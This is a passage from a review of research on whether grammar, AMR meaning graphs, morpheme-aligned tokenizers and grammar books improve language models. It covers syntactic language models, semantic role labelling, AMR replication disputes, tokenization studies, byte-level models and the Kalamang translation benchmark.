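(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)

S marks the sentence and VP marks the verb phrase. The model predicts each marker the same way it predicts a word, so by the time it reaches "mice" it has already started a verb phrase.

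This makes it harder to compute how probable a sentence is. As *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021) explains, the model's probabilities for the sentence with each possible parse have to be added up. If the model gives "old men and women" a probability of 0.0003 with one reading and 0.0001 with the other, the phrase's total probability is 0.0004. A long sentence has too many parses to go through, so researchers use a separate parser to propose the few hundred most likely ones.

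*A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested these models at the largest scale so far, with up to a billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens of text. Most earlier studies used no more than 300 million parameters and 15 billion tokens. The parse markers make the text much longer, which gives the model more computation for each word. To separate this effect from that of grammar, Wang and colleagues trained other models on text with meaningless "pause" tokens after every word. The table compares a plain model, one with two pauses after each token, and one that wrote parses and marked the end of each phrase twice.

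| Model size and test | Plain | With pauses | With parses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million, grammar (BLiMP) | 72.3 | 72.7 | 83.7 |
| 500 million, summaries | 23.1 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 1 billion, grammar (BLiMP) | 79.7 | 80.4 | 81.0 |
| 1 billion, average of 11 tasks | 53.2 | 55.8 | 55.9 |

The 11 tasks mostly test common sense or school knowledge. On these, the larger model with parses beat the plain one by 2.7 points. The model with pauses did equally well, so extra computation is enough to explain the gain, without any help from grammar. On BLiMP, the parses still had an advantage, though a much smaller one than in the 500-million-parameter models.

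Sutton would predict a shrinking advantage. The comparison is loose, however, because the smaller models learned from about 0.8 billion tokens of BBC news and the larger ones from 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, so model size, amount of text and kind of text all changed together. The same figures are also the best evidence in this section that structure can save data. The 500-million-parameter model with parses scored 83.7 on BLiMP, higher than the plain model with twice the parameters and vastly more text. However, the parser that analysed its sentences had learned from labelled examples, which aren't included in the 0.8 billion tokens.

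How firmly the designers imposed the structure also mattered. In some of the 500-million-parameter models, Wang and colleagues restricted attention so that, once a phrase was complete, the model could attend only to a summary of the phrase and not to its individual words. These models kept their advantage on BLiMP but scored only 20.7 on summarization, below the plain model. The models that wrote the markers without restricted attention did better. Goldblum and colleagues also favour such mild preferences over fixed restrictions.

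For a developer with plenty of English text, parses improve the system's grammar only slightly. They also made the text about 3.2 times as long, and the system needs a parser in both training and testing. The method should be more useful to a team with little text, but a language with little text seldom has the hand-parsed sentences needed to train a good parser.

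## Whether supplying grammar and meaning structures improves a trained model

Most teams start with a language model that another company has trained, so the simplest way for them to use grammar is to run a parser on each sentence and give the model the parse along with the text. Researchers have tried this with three generations of models: networks trained for a single task, the pretrained models of about 2018 to 2020, and large language models.

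### Semantic role labelling

Semantic role labelling means finding who did what to whom, where and when. In "The dog bit the man in the park", a program has to label the dog as the biter, the man as the one bitten and the park as the place. The subject of "bit" is usually the biter, so researchers long assumed that a program needed a parse to do this well. In 2017 two groups built neural networks that did well without a parse.

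In *Syntax Role for Neural Semantic Role Labeling*, Li, He and colleagues (2020) measured how much a parse still helped. They added a component that updates each word's numbers using those of the words linked to it in the parse. They ran the system without a pretrained model and then with five different ones. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, on newspaper text. F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is the share of a program's answers that are right and R is the share of the right answers it finds.

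| Pretrained model | Without parses | With parses | Share of the gap to 100 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 89.2 | 11% |
| ELMo | 90.0 | 91.1 | 11% |
| BERT | 91.4 | 91.8 | 5% |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 91.7 | 3% |
| XLNet | 91.5 | 91.6 | 1% |
| ALBERT | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0% |

Pretraining alone added up to 3.8 points (last column), more than twice what a parse added to the system without pretraining. This shows that the gain from a parse did not shrink mainly because a better model left less to improve. Li and colleagues suspect that a parse adds less to pretrained models because they pick up some syntax from plain text.

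Swayamdipta, Peters and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Syntax in Deep Water*, tried a simpler kind of structure. Shallow syntax divides a sentence into short phrases without showing how they fit together, as in "[the dog] [was sleeping] [on] [the mat]". Marking these phrases raised a network's score on full parsing from 88.9 to 90.8 without pretraining, but only from 94.1 to 94.3 with ELMo. With ELMo, the phrases also hardly changed the results for finding names and made sentiment analysis slightly worse. None of the differences from ELMo alone was significant, and a version that used the phrases during pretraining did no better. The program that marked the phrases had an F1 of 97, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain these results.

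### Graphs with no linguistic information

When a parse raises a model's score, grammar may not be the reason, because the component that processes the parse also makes the network bigger and gives it another way to combine information from different words. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *An Empirical Revisiting of Linguistic Knowledge Fusion in Language Understanding Tasks* by replacing the linguistic graphs with trivial ones. One linked each word to its neighbours. The other was a balanced tree, which repeatedly divides a sentence in half regardless of its grammar, so that "the old dog barked" becomes "the old" and "dog barked". They chose the labels on the links at random.

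The table shows average scores on eight standard tests of language understanding, for two sizes of RoBERTa.

| Structure added | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Parse | 86.6 | 89.0 |
| Balanced tree | 87.1 | 89.5 |
| Meaning graph | 87.0 | 89.3 |
| Links between neighbours | 87.2 | 89.7 |

Both trivial graphs did slightly better than the linguistic graphs they replaced. Yu and colleagues then removed the graph on two of the tests. On one of them, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller model scored 79.0 by itself and 81.0 with a meaning graph. Without the graph, it scored 80.4 when its final decision drew on the numbers for all the words, and 81.2 with extra transformer layers. In earlier studies that compared a model with a parse against the bare model, some of the benefit credited to grammar therefore probably came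 from the larger network.

This criticism does not explain all of the gains in semantic role labelling. One of Li and colleagues' systems, which used ELMo, scored 88.7 without parses, 89.5 with parses from a weak parser, 89.8 with parses from a better one and 90.5 with handmade parses. A bigger network would not explain why more accurate parses helped more. Each of the eight tests that Yu and colleagues used also requires a single judgement about a sentence or a pair of sentences, so these tests may need less grammar than labelling every role.

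### The dispute over AMR

An AMR graph is closer to a sentence's meaning than a parse is, so it might help where a parse does not. Ho (2025), in *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, gives the example "The boy wants the girl to believe him". Written out as text, its graph is:

```
(w / want-01
   :ARG0 (b / boy)
   :ARG1 (b2 / believe-01
      :ARG0 (g / girl)
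      :ARG1 b))
```

Codes such as "w" and "b2" name the points of the graph, and "want-01" is a numbered sense of the verb. ARG0 marks the one who wants or believes, and ARG1 marks the thing wanted or the person believed. The boy's code, "b", appears again in the last line, which shows that "him" means the boy. Readers of the sentence have to infer this. "The boy wanted the girl to believe him" has the same graph, because AMR leaves out tense.

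AMR had helped older systems with tasks such as summarisation, but the first results with large language models were discouraging. In 2024 Jin and colleagues added AMR graphs to prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on average the answers got worse.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggested in *SR-LLM* that the notation might be the problem, since it rarely appears in training data. They used fixed rules to turn each graph, parse or logical formula into plain English sentences, then had GPT-4o mini polish them. Adding these descriptions to the prompt improved average results across the three kinds of structure on all ten tasks for the small Llama 3.1 8B, on eight for GPT-3.5, and on only four for GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the three models.

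This looks like the pattern in semantic role labelling, where the benefit shrank as models improved. But GPT-4o produced many of the structures and GPT-4o mini polished the descriptions, so the two weaker models may have benefited from a stronger model's analysis of the sentence.

The largest gains came from fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on all ten tasks together, with structures in half of the examples. In one task, PAWS, a model decides whether two sentences made of nearly the same words mean the same thing, as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" do not. The headline gain of 12.38 points on PAWS is the difference between the trained model's scores with and without structures in the prompt. Compared with a model trained on text alone, the gain was 12.1 points on PAWS and 19.4 on SNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts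 it or does neither.

Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026), in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, tried to reproduce these results. The original code was not public, so they followed the published description as closely as they could. They left out one of the ten tasks because a GPT-4o model had produced its training data from unpublished prompts. They used only AMR, which had been the most helpful of the three structures, and added a second model, Qwen3 8B. For each condition, they searched for the best learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, and then trained with five random seeds.

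These results are for Llama trained on all the tasks together. The scores are BLEU for translation, exact match for database queries and F1 for the rest.

| Task | Zhang, text only | Zhang, with structures | Nguyen, text only | Nguyen, with AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning or not (PAWS) | 68.9 | 81.0 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| Does it follow (SNLI) | 35.5 | 54.9 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Database queries (SPIDER) | 41.2 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
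| Protein interactions (PubMed45) | 78.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 71.7 |
| English to German | 29.1 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 29.2 |

SNLI has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33. Zhang and colleagues' baseline of 35.5 was hardly better, even though the model had trained on 10,000 examples of the task. BERT, a far smaller model from 2018, reaches about 91. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the earlier experiment was probably set up wrongly. On seven of the nine tasks, their Llama trained on text alone beat the score Zhang and colleagues had reported with structures.

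However, a weak baseline does not explain every difference. On translation, the two baselines were almost equal, but Zhang and colleagues found a gain of 1.2 points and the re-run found 0.2. On protein interactions, the original baseline was stronger than the re-run's. The original gains on both tasks were small, and the original scores include two structures that the re-run did not test.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a separate model for each task, which gave 36 comparisons (nine tasks, two models, two ways of training). They found two significant differences. Qwen did worse with AMR on SNLI, and Llama did better with it on SPIDER, where the model turns a question into a database query. If AMR made no difference, a 5 per cent test would give about 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 significant results by chance. The published averages and standard deviations do not quite match the published p-values.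 An ordinary t-test using those averages and standard deviations gives two or three significant results, mostly on other tasks, but again in both directions.

SPIDER is the best remaining hint that AMR helps. In joint training, AMR raised the score by 1.2 points for Llama, 2.7 for Qwen and 2.4 for a much larger Llama (70 billion parameters). But when Nguyen and colleagues trained the same models on SPIDER alone, all three did slightly worse with AMR. Across all nine tasks and both ways of training, the larger Llama did better with AMR in nine of 18 comparisons. They ran it only once per condition, so this is weak evidence. The study could easily have missed a gain of one point, but it is unlikely to have missed a gain of 12.

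### Harder tasks and a test of what the graph adds

On five of the nine tasks the models scored over 90 without AMR, which left little room for improvement. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added four tasks with longer texts, and placed each AMR graph directly after the sentence it represented. One task was to summarise news articles, and another was to identify the participants in an event. For example, given a passage about Saddam Hussein's Iraq and the word "exterminated", the model had to answer that the victims were "opponents" and the place was "Iraq". With AMR, Llama's score on this task fell from 50.0 to 49.1 when it was trained jointly, and rose from 49.4 to 50.1 when it was trained on the task alone. Results on the other long-text tasks were similarly mixed or slightly worse with AMR, although AMR had helped older models with both events and summaries.

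A program derives the graph from the sentence alone, so the graph contains no new information. At best it makes the relations in the sentence easier for a model to find. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether it does by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe the relations in 178 AMR graphs in plain English. They then compared two probabilities:

P(description | sentence, AMR) and P(description | sentence)

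If the graph helps a model find the relations, the first should be much higher. They reported the result as perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

For Llama without fine-tuning, adding the graph lowered the perplexity of the descriptions from 4.42 to 3.64. But the graph might help only because it repeats words that appear in the description, or because it makes short factual statements more likely. So Nguyen and colleagues also tried a list of the concepts in the graph, without any relations. For a sentence about a basketball season, the list began "season, ordinal-entity, 30, league". The list lowered the perplexity to 3.72, almost as much as the full graph. For Qwen without fine-tuning, the list worked better than the graph.

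In six of the eight model versions tested, the full graph still did better than the list, by 0.1 at most. The relations may therefore add a little, but most of the improvement came from the list of concepts.

### Whether models have already learned the structure

The leading explanation for these results is that models have already learned the structure during pretraining. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) review the evidence for this in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. A model's preference for one sentence over another is not enough by itself to show that it has learned structure. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the latter uses rarer words.

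Researchers use matched pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, as in BLiMP. After "The keys to the cabinet", GPT-2 should give "are" a higher probability than "is". In one such test, it gave the right verb the higher probability every time for plural subjects and 79 per cent of the time for singular ones. People produce the right verb in about 85 per cent of such sentences.

A model might pass this test by remembering common phrases. Ahuja and colleagues excluded that possibility by training models on text in which every subject stood next to its verb. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is" to "The key to the cabinets are", so they had learned that a verb agrees with its subject even though no training example ruled out agreement with the nearest noun. Other researchers have checked whether a model uses the structure it represents by changing its internal numbers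 and observing how its output changed.

The evidence is mostly limited to English. A simple model that only counts short strings of words does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, so a good score there does not always require grammar. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to commentaries on the article, Futrell and Mahowald also accept that the parses inside models "can be wrong" and do not always generalise as people's do.

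Some of the commentators reject the claim altogether. In passages quoted in the reply, Murphy and colleagues write that models "fail to capture fundamental principles of linguistic structure", and Bolhuis and colleagues call them "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic models of strings of words, whereas people have a mental system that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings can still learn a hierarchy, as children do from a stream of sound. They also dispute one of the critics' tests, which asks a model to pretend that "glart" can mean both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing, and say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. They admit they chose the most fanciful example, but they were not sure of the answer themselves, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics intended.

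Much of this argument is about whether models resemble people, but a developer only needs to know whether the model has enough structure for the task. The strongest evidence against the idea that models have already learned this structure comes from handmade parses. Li and colleagues cite an ELMo-based system for labelling the roles of whole phrases that scored 88.2 with automatic parses and 92.2 with handmade ones. If ELMo had already learned all the relevant structure, perfect parses would have added nothing. However, the test favoured handmade parses. Annotators had attached the role labels to phrases in those same parses, so a perfect parse shows where each phrase begins and ends.

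Nguyen and colleagues used AMR graphs produced by a parser, so errors in the graphs may have hidden a benefit. Smatch, the usual measure of such errors, splits two graphs into small statements, such as "the one who wants is the boy", and computes an F1 score from 0 to 1 for how well they match. In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) reported a score of 0.81 for a parser from the same 2022 work as the one in the re-run, so roughly a fifth of its statements may have been wrong or missing. Nguyen and colleagues reply that anyone who uses AMR will have this problem. That is a good answer for a developer, but it doesn't settle whether accurate graphs would help.

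Unfamiliar notation is a less likely reason for the null result. Nguyen and colleagues first taught some of their models to turn AMR graphs back into sentences. These models reached BLEU scores of about 46, close to the best specialised system's 47.4, but the graphs still did not improve their results on the other tasks.

Training a model directly on clues to structure does not reliably help either. In *Better Boundary Prediction Does Not Guarantee Better Structural Representation*, Zhou, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to restore missing punctuation, which often marks the edges of phrases. The models got much better at punctuation, but scores improved in only 9 of 51 combinations of model and task, two of them significantly.

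### Writing the structure out

Some users need the parse or graph itself, for example to search a collection of old texts for a grammatical construction or to pass facts to another program. A model that uses grammar well can still be bad at writing out a grammatical analysis, as fluent speakers often are.

Coppola (2026) reports in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* that a language model asked to write out a full parse named the right head (the word on which another word depends) for only 12.4 per cent of words. The model was right 95 per cent of the time when it only had to decide what a phrase belongs to, such as whether "with the telescope" in "I saw the man with the telescope" belongs to the seeing or to the man. Coppola was promoting a system that combines a language model with a handwritten grammar, so the low figure may not show the best a model can do. *Step-by-step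 Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing* (2025) found that models parsed more accurately when the prompt asked for word classes first and then the links between words.

Coppola also answers Sutton by arguing that formal grammars lost because linguists had to write every rule and label every example, and that a language model can now do much of that work. The handwritten grammar gave the correct logical form for all 33 test sentences once their ambiguities had been resolved. That is too few sentences to show that it would cover ordinary text, where earlier grammars failed.

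Fine-tuning works better than prompting. Ho fine-tuned four small general-purpose models to write AMR graphs, using an ordinary gaming graphics card. The best, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, reached a Smatch score of 0.804, compared with a published score of 0.854 for the best specialised parser Ho cites. Kumar and colleagues obtained 0.837 for the parser from the same work, and 0.845 for the best of the six parsers they tested. They left general language models out of their main comparison because those models parsed much less accurately. Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026, so it is unclear whether a current model could match the specialised parsers without fine-tuning.

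Indirect evidence suggests that GPT-4o was already usable for this purpose in 2025. Zhang and colleagues compared its AMR graphs with those of a leading specialised parser, and the choice of parser changed most of their task results by less than a point. This could mean that GPT-4o's graphs were good or that graph quality mattered little to those tasks. The results with trivial graphs make the second explanation plausible.

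A user who needs correct graphs also needs to know which ones may be wrong. Kumar and colleagues tried to detect bad graphs by checking whether a parser's best few candidates agreed. This method scored 0.265 on average for the most reliable parser, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding graphs at random and 1 is perfect.

Even general-purpose models depend on specialists' work when they are trained to produce AMR. Ho added no grammar to the models' design, but trained them on 55,635 English sentences, each paired with its AMR graph.

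## Whether text should be divided along the lines of word structure

A team can leave parses and AMR graphs out of a language model, but it has to divide the text somehow. In most models a separate program, the tokenizer, does this using rules that stay fixed once training starts. An engineer can change where the tokenizer splits words without changing the rest of the model, which makes tokenization an unusually clean test of whether linguistic units help. If they do, a model that receives "walked" as "walk" and "ed" should do better than one that receives it as "w" and "alked".

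### How tokenizers cut words

The usual method of dividing text into tokens is byte-pair encoding (BPE). The program starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, and joins that pair into a new token. It repeats this until it has the number of tokens the designer wants. Suppose the sample contains "walked" five times, "talked" four times, "baked" three times and "key" twice. The program first joins "k" and "e", which occur together 14 times, while "e" and "d" occur together 12 times. In "walked", the new token "ke" crosses the boundary between the stem "walk" and the ending "-ed".

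| Step | Pair joined | Occurrences | "walked" | "baked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | w a l k e d | b a k e d |
| 1 | k + e | 14 | w a l ke d | b a ke d |
| 2 | ke + d | 12 | w a l ked | b a ked |
| 3 | a + l | 9 | w al ked | b a ked |
| 4 | al + ked | 9 | w alked | b a ked |

Three of the four words end in "-ed", but "ed" is not a token because it always follows a "k" in this sample. A larger sample would include "played" and "opened", so "ed" would probably become a token, but similar mismatches still happen.

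The unigram method works in the opposite direction. It starts with a very long list of candidate pieces, typically a million, and estimates a probability for each. It then drops the least useful pieces until the list is short enough. To cut a word, it picks the division whose pieces have the highest product of probabilities. With made-up numbers for "walked":

P(walk) × P(ed) = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

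P(walked) = 0.000004

P(w) × P(alked) = 0.002 × 0.0001 = 0.0000002

The method chooses the first division. It contains no grammar, but it favours pieces that occur in many words, and morphemes often do. *MinGram* (Land, 2026) gives examples from real tokenizers. The last word is Finnish for "we would travel".

| Morphemes | BPE | Unigram |
|---|---|---|
| space + ship | sp + aces + hip | space + ship |
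| colour + ed | col + oured | colour + ed |
| ultra + modern | ult + ram + od + ern | ul + tra + modern |
| out + spoken | out + spoken | outs + po + ken |
| matkusta + isi + mme | mat + kusta + isimme | matkust + a + isi + mme |

Unigram usually comes closer to the morphemes, though not with "outspoken".

### The 70-language study

Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, asked whether models do better where their tokenizers cut words at morpheme boundaries. They took the boundaries from Universal Dependencies, the annotation scheme that Manning had held up as an example in 2015. A program compared each word with its dictionary form, so it split "launched" into "launch + ed" by comparing it with "launch".

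They then scored the tokenizers of five existing model families on recall, the share of true boundaries at which the tokenizer cuts, and precision, the share of its cuts that fall on a true boundary. A tokenizer that cuts "books" into "boo", "k" and "s" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

Arnett and colleagues compared these scores with the models' published results on seven tasks. Alignment explained 2.4 per cent of the variation in results when measured by recall and 0.5 per cent when measured by precision. Models with better-aligned tokenizers tended to do slightly worse.

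The negative relationship may have little to do with morphemes. A tokenizer cuts words into small fragments in languages it was hardly trained on, which raises its recall, and the model is usually weak in the same languages. The analysis accounted for each language's share of the training data, but for several models only outside estimates of that share exist. All the tokenizers were also poorly aligned, with average precision between 0.11 and 0.23, so the study could not show how a well-aligned tokenizer would perform.

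### The Telugu study

Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained 72 small models from scratch in Telugu, Hindi and English, and changed only the tokenizer. Telugu, a language of southern India, builds long words by adding one suffix after another. For some models they first split the words with Morfessor, a program that guesses morphemes from plain text. These are the average scores in Telugu over all tasks:

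| Tokens in the vocabulary | BPE | Morfessor, then BPE | Unigram | Morfessor, then unigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 66.4 | 68.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 |
| 16,384 | 65.0 | 67.1 | 74.8 | 74.1 |
| 50,277 | 65.8 | 67.3 | 77.3 | 75.6 |

Splitting words into likely morphemes raised the scores of BPE models by about two points. It did little for unigram models and lowered their scores when the vocabulary was large. Switching from BPE to unigram made a bigger difference, between 7 and 12 points.

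Alignment correlated moderately with performance on parsing, finding names and labelling parts of speech. The rank correlation between recall and score was 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. Alignment still predicted results on these tasks after Vemula and colleagues controlled for the choice of algorithm, but it did not predict results on classifying texts or judging similarity. The correlation is based on only 18 tokenizers and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The team ran many such tests, so it could be a chance result.

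Unigram's large advantage is also uncertain. In a later comparison of similarly small models, *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2026) found that plain unigram beat plain BPE in Telugu by only 0.1 to 2.6 points on four tasks.

### How both studies can be right

The two studies asked different questions. Arnett and colleagues compared finished models across languages. Those models differ in much more than their tokenizers, so a gain of two points within one language would be almost invisible. Vemula and colleagues varied only the tokenizer, so they could detect a small effect. However, they tested only small models and had enough tokenizers for a full analysis only in Telugu.

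The languages differ as well. European languages are over-represented among the 70, and the sample leaves out Arabic and Hebrew because their morphemes are not simply joined end to end. The Arabic "kataba" (he wrote) and "kātib" (writer) share the consonants k-t-b but have different vowels among them, so no cut separates the morphemes. The sample also leaves out Chinese and Vietnamese, where words have few endings. Telugu builds words with chains of suffixes, which makes it close to the best case for cutting at morphemes.

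Differences between the tasks explain part of the remaining difference in results. In Telugu, alignment with word structure seemed to help when the model had to label the grammar of individual words. Most tasks in the larger study did not require this, though one did because it tested whether verbs agree with their subjects.

Model size may matter too. The Telugu models had 8.5 million parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary, while the models in the larger study had between 560 million and 70 billion. A large model that has seen "col + oured" thousands of times can learn that it means the same as "colour" plus an ending. Neither study tested this explanation, and doing so would require large models that differ only in where they cut words.

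### Unigram and random cuts in 2026

Land trained the same small English model 20 times with each of nine tokenizers. The main measure was bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text using the model's predictions. An English letter takes one byte, and a lower score is better. BPE was worst at 0.7138, and Land's simplified version of unigram was best at 0.7123.

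The ranking was reliable, but the gap is only 0.2 per cent and alignment does not explain it. Standard unigram matched English morphemes best by a wide margin but came fifth, and two tokenizers that matched them less well than BPE still beat it. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) also cites a finding by Schaeffer and Koyejo that fewer bits per byte need not mean a better model. BPE did also come last on Land's benchmark tasks, though those scores were noisy.

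Another way to reduce the effect of bad cuts is BPE dropout, which randomly skips some merges, so the model sees "walked" sometimes as "w + alked" and sometimes as "w + al + ked". In *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026) tried this in six languages. Dropout generally helped most when they used it in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and the gains were largest for models with only 100 megabytes of pretraining text.

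On average, dropout's random cuts fell on morpheme boundaries only slightly more often than the ordinary cuts did, and many of the best-aligned versions of a word came up less than 5 per cent of the time. This suggests that dropout doesn't work by exposing the model to morphemes. Visser and colleagues then inserted correct morpheme splits during fine-tuning. This improved models pretrained without dropout by 0.4 and 0.6 per cent on two tasks, and models pretrained with it by about 0.1 per cent on each. Correct morphemes therefore helped a little, but random variation, which doesn't need a dictionary of morphemes, had already supplied most of the benefit.

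Results can also change with the model's design. *LAMB* (2026) reports that a tokenizer guided by morphology gave the best results for finding names in Latin with one design, but that the tokenizer's effect depended on the design and training settings.

### Models that read bytes

A model can also read single bytes instead of using a tokenizer. This removes any assumption about words, but it makes the input sequence for English text about four times as long, so the model needs far more computation to read it.

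For *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta and the University of Washington trained over 1,300 models on fixed compute budgets. On the smallest budget, the best character-level model reached 1.27 bits per byte, against 1.06 for BPE. With 200 times as much compute, they reached 0.90 and 0.85. BPE still did better, but its lead was only about a quarter as large. The best average token length also fell slowly as budgets grew.

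*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models with ordinary tokens did better than byte models at equal computation. At an equal number of parameters, the byte models did better because they do more computation on the same text. They also had two training aids that the token models lacked. Their clearest advantage was on tasks such as changing letters within words, where the largest byte model scored 99.9 per cent and the largest token model 80.8. According to *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026), the extra computation that bytes require shrinks with scale for models that predict text in order, but not for those that fill in masked text through repeated refinement.

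Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, investigated why tokens help by adding their effects to a byte model one at a time. Covering four times as much text in each training step helped considerably. So did marking where each token starts, even when they removed the marks for testing. They attribute the benefit of the marks partly to the match between tokens and morphemes. But they took the marks from a BPE tokenizer and did not compare them with true morpheme boundaries, so some other property of the tokens could be responsible.

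### Models that learn where to cut

H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) describe in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, reads bytes but learns to group them. A small network turns each byte into a list of numbers and compares neighbouring lists:

p = ½ × (1 − similarity)

The similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and a new chunk starts wherever p is at least 0.5. A much larger network then processes one list per chunk, and a third network turns the results back into bytes. The three networks train together, which moves the boundaries to where they improve the predictions. A second level can group the chunks into larger chunks.

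The table shows average scores on seven tasks for models with the same training text and about the same computation.

| How the model divides text | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | 1.3 billion | 55.5 |
| Learned, one level | 1.3 billion | 56.2 |
| At spaces | 1.6 billion | 57.1 |
| Learned, two levels | 1.6 billion | 58.2 |

Learned division beat BPE, but so did a handwritten rule that cuts at spaces, and by a wider margin than the one-level H-Net. The two best models also had more parameters. Much of the gain may therefore come from the layered design and its size rather than from learning where to cut.

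The chunks mostly aren't morphemes. Hwang and colleagues found that the one-level model cut mainly at spaces, while the two-level model sometimes grouped words together, as with "such as". In an example from *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), a standard H-Net cut "checking" after "ch" and an improved version kept the word whole, so neither split it into "check" and "-ing".

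Vemula and Krishnamurthy measured how closely H-Net's chunks match morphemes in 18 languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was below 0.1 in every language, although their versions of H-Net were tiny and its chunks can span several words. They also tested a segmental model, which adds up the probabilities of every way of cutting a word. It scored from 0.26 in Telugu to 0.65 in Hindi. In English, its division of "reaping" changed early in training from "rea + ping" to "reap + ing". In Tamil, it divided one word correctly but later switched to a wrong division, so the morphemes were apparently not the best units for predicting the text.

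When they trained small models on the different divisions, first splitting words with Morfessor gave the best results overall. Doing this before applying BPE, for instance, raised the parsing score in Telugu from 66.3 to 69.2 but left the score in Hindi almost unchanged. So a bias towards morphemes can still help a small model, and a program can supply that bias without a linguist marking the boundaries.

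### What each outcome would mean for the three views

In these experiments, dividing text at morphemes gave modest gains in small models, mainly with BPE. None of them shows gains in large models with plenty of text. Such gains would strongly support the specialists' view of model design, but if the method failed to help large models, that would not affect their case about data and testing.

If Sutton is right, fixed tokenizers will eventually disappear, and Hwang and colleagues cite the bitter lesson as a reason to replace them. The clearest confirmation would be plain byte models overtaking BPE at equal computation, but so far they have only narrowed the gap. H-Net is partial evidence for his view because it learns its boundaries, though its designers chose the layers and a target for average chunk length. These choices are general assumptions, like convolution in vision, and do not describe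 any language.

When H-Net learns to divide text, it relies heavily on spaces rather than morphemes. This fits Rogers's view that the knowledge is in the text, because writers put the spaces there. If the learned chunks had been morphemes, linguists would have been right about the units, but engineers would still not have needed to build them in. In Chinese, which is written without spaces, the two-level H-Net predicted text better than the version that cuts at spaces. It also scored 66.3 on a test of what pronouns refer to, compared with 59.9 for a model with an ordinary tokenizer.

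## Languages with little written data

Chinese has enough text for a model to learn its own units, but most languages do not. *Hire a Linguist!* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 95 per cent of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have too little text to train a language model, while 60 per cent have a grammar book and 75 per cent a dictionary. Defenders of linguistic knowledge expect their case to be strongest for languages with little text, because there is not enough data to replace that knowledge.

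### The Kalamang test

In 2024 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested this expectation in "A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book". The benchmark uses Kalamang, an endangered language from the Karas Islands in Indonesia. Language models had been trained on almost no Kalamang text. The linguist Eline Visser had compiled a Kalamang dictionary and written a 500-page grammar with over 1,000 translated example sentences. A model receives the grammar in its prompt, along with a word list and about 400 more translated sentences, then translates 50 sentences into Kalamang and 50 into English. A linguist who did not know Kalamang read the book and attempted the same task.

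The test is scored with chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the letter sequences in a translation overlap with those in a reference translation. According to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), the first attempt at translating into Kalamang scored 45.8, using only selected parts of the book because the whole did not fit in the prompt. Opitz and colleagues point out that even the largest models did considerably worse than the linguist at that stage. Later in 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book, scored 59.1, above the human result.

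Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, doubt that this comparison means much. The test sentences were few, short and easy. The human translator may have learned from some of them while translating others, and later rated both their own translations and Gemini's without being fluent in Kalamang. chrF also ignores word order, a large part of what a grammar describes.

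### Explanations and example sentences

A grammar book contains both rules and translated examples, and a good score alone does not show which of the two the model used. Aycock and colleagues therefore separated them by hand. The examples made up less than a fifth of the text. The researchers gave one part or both to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is cheaper than the Pro version, and scored the results with chrF++, which does account for word order.

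| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

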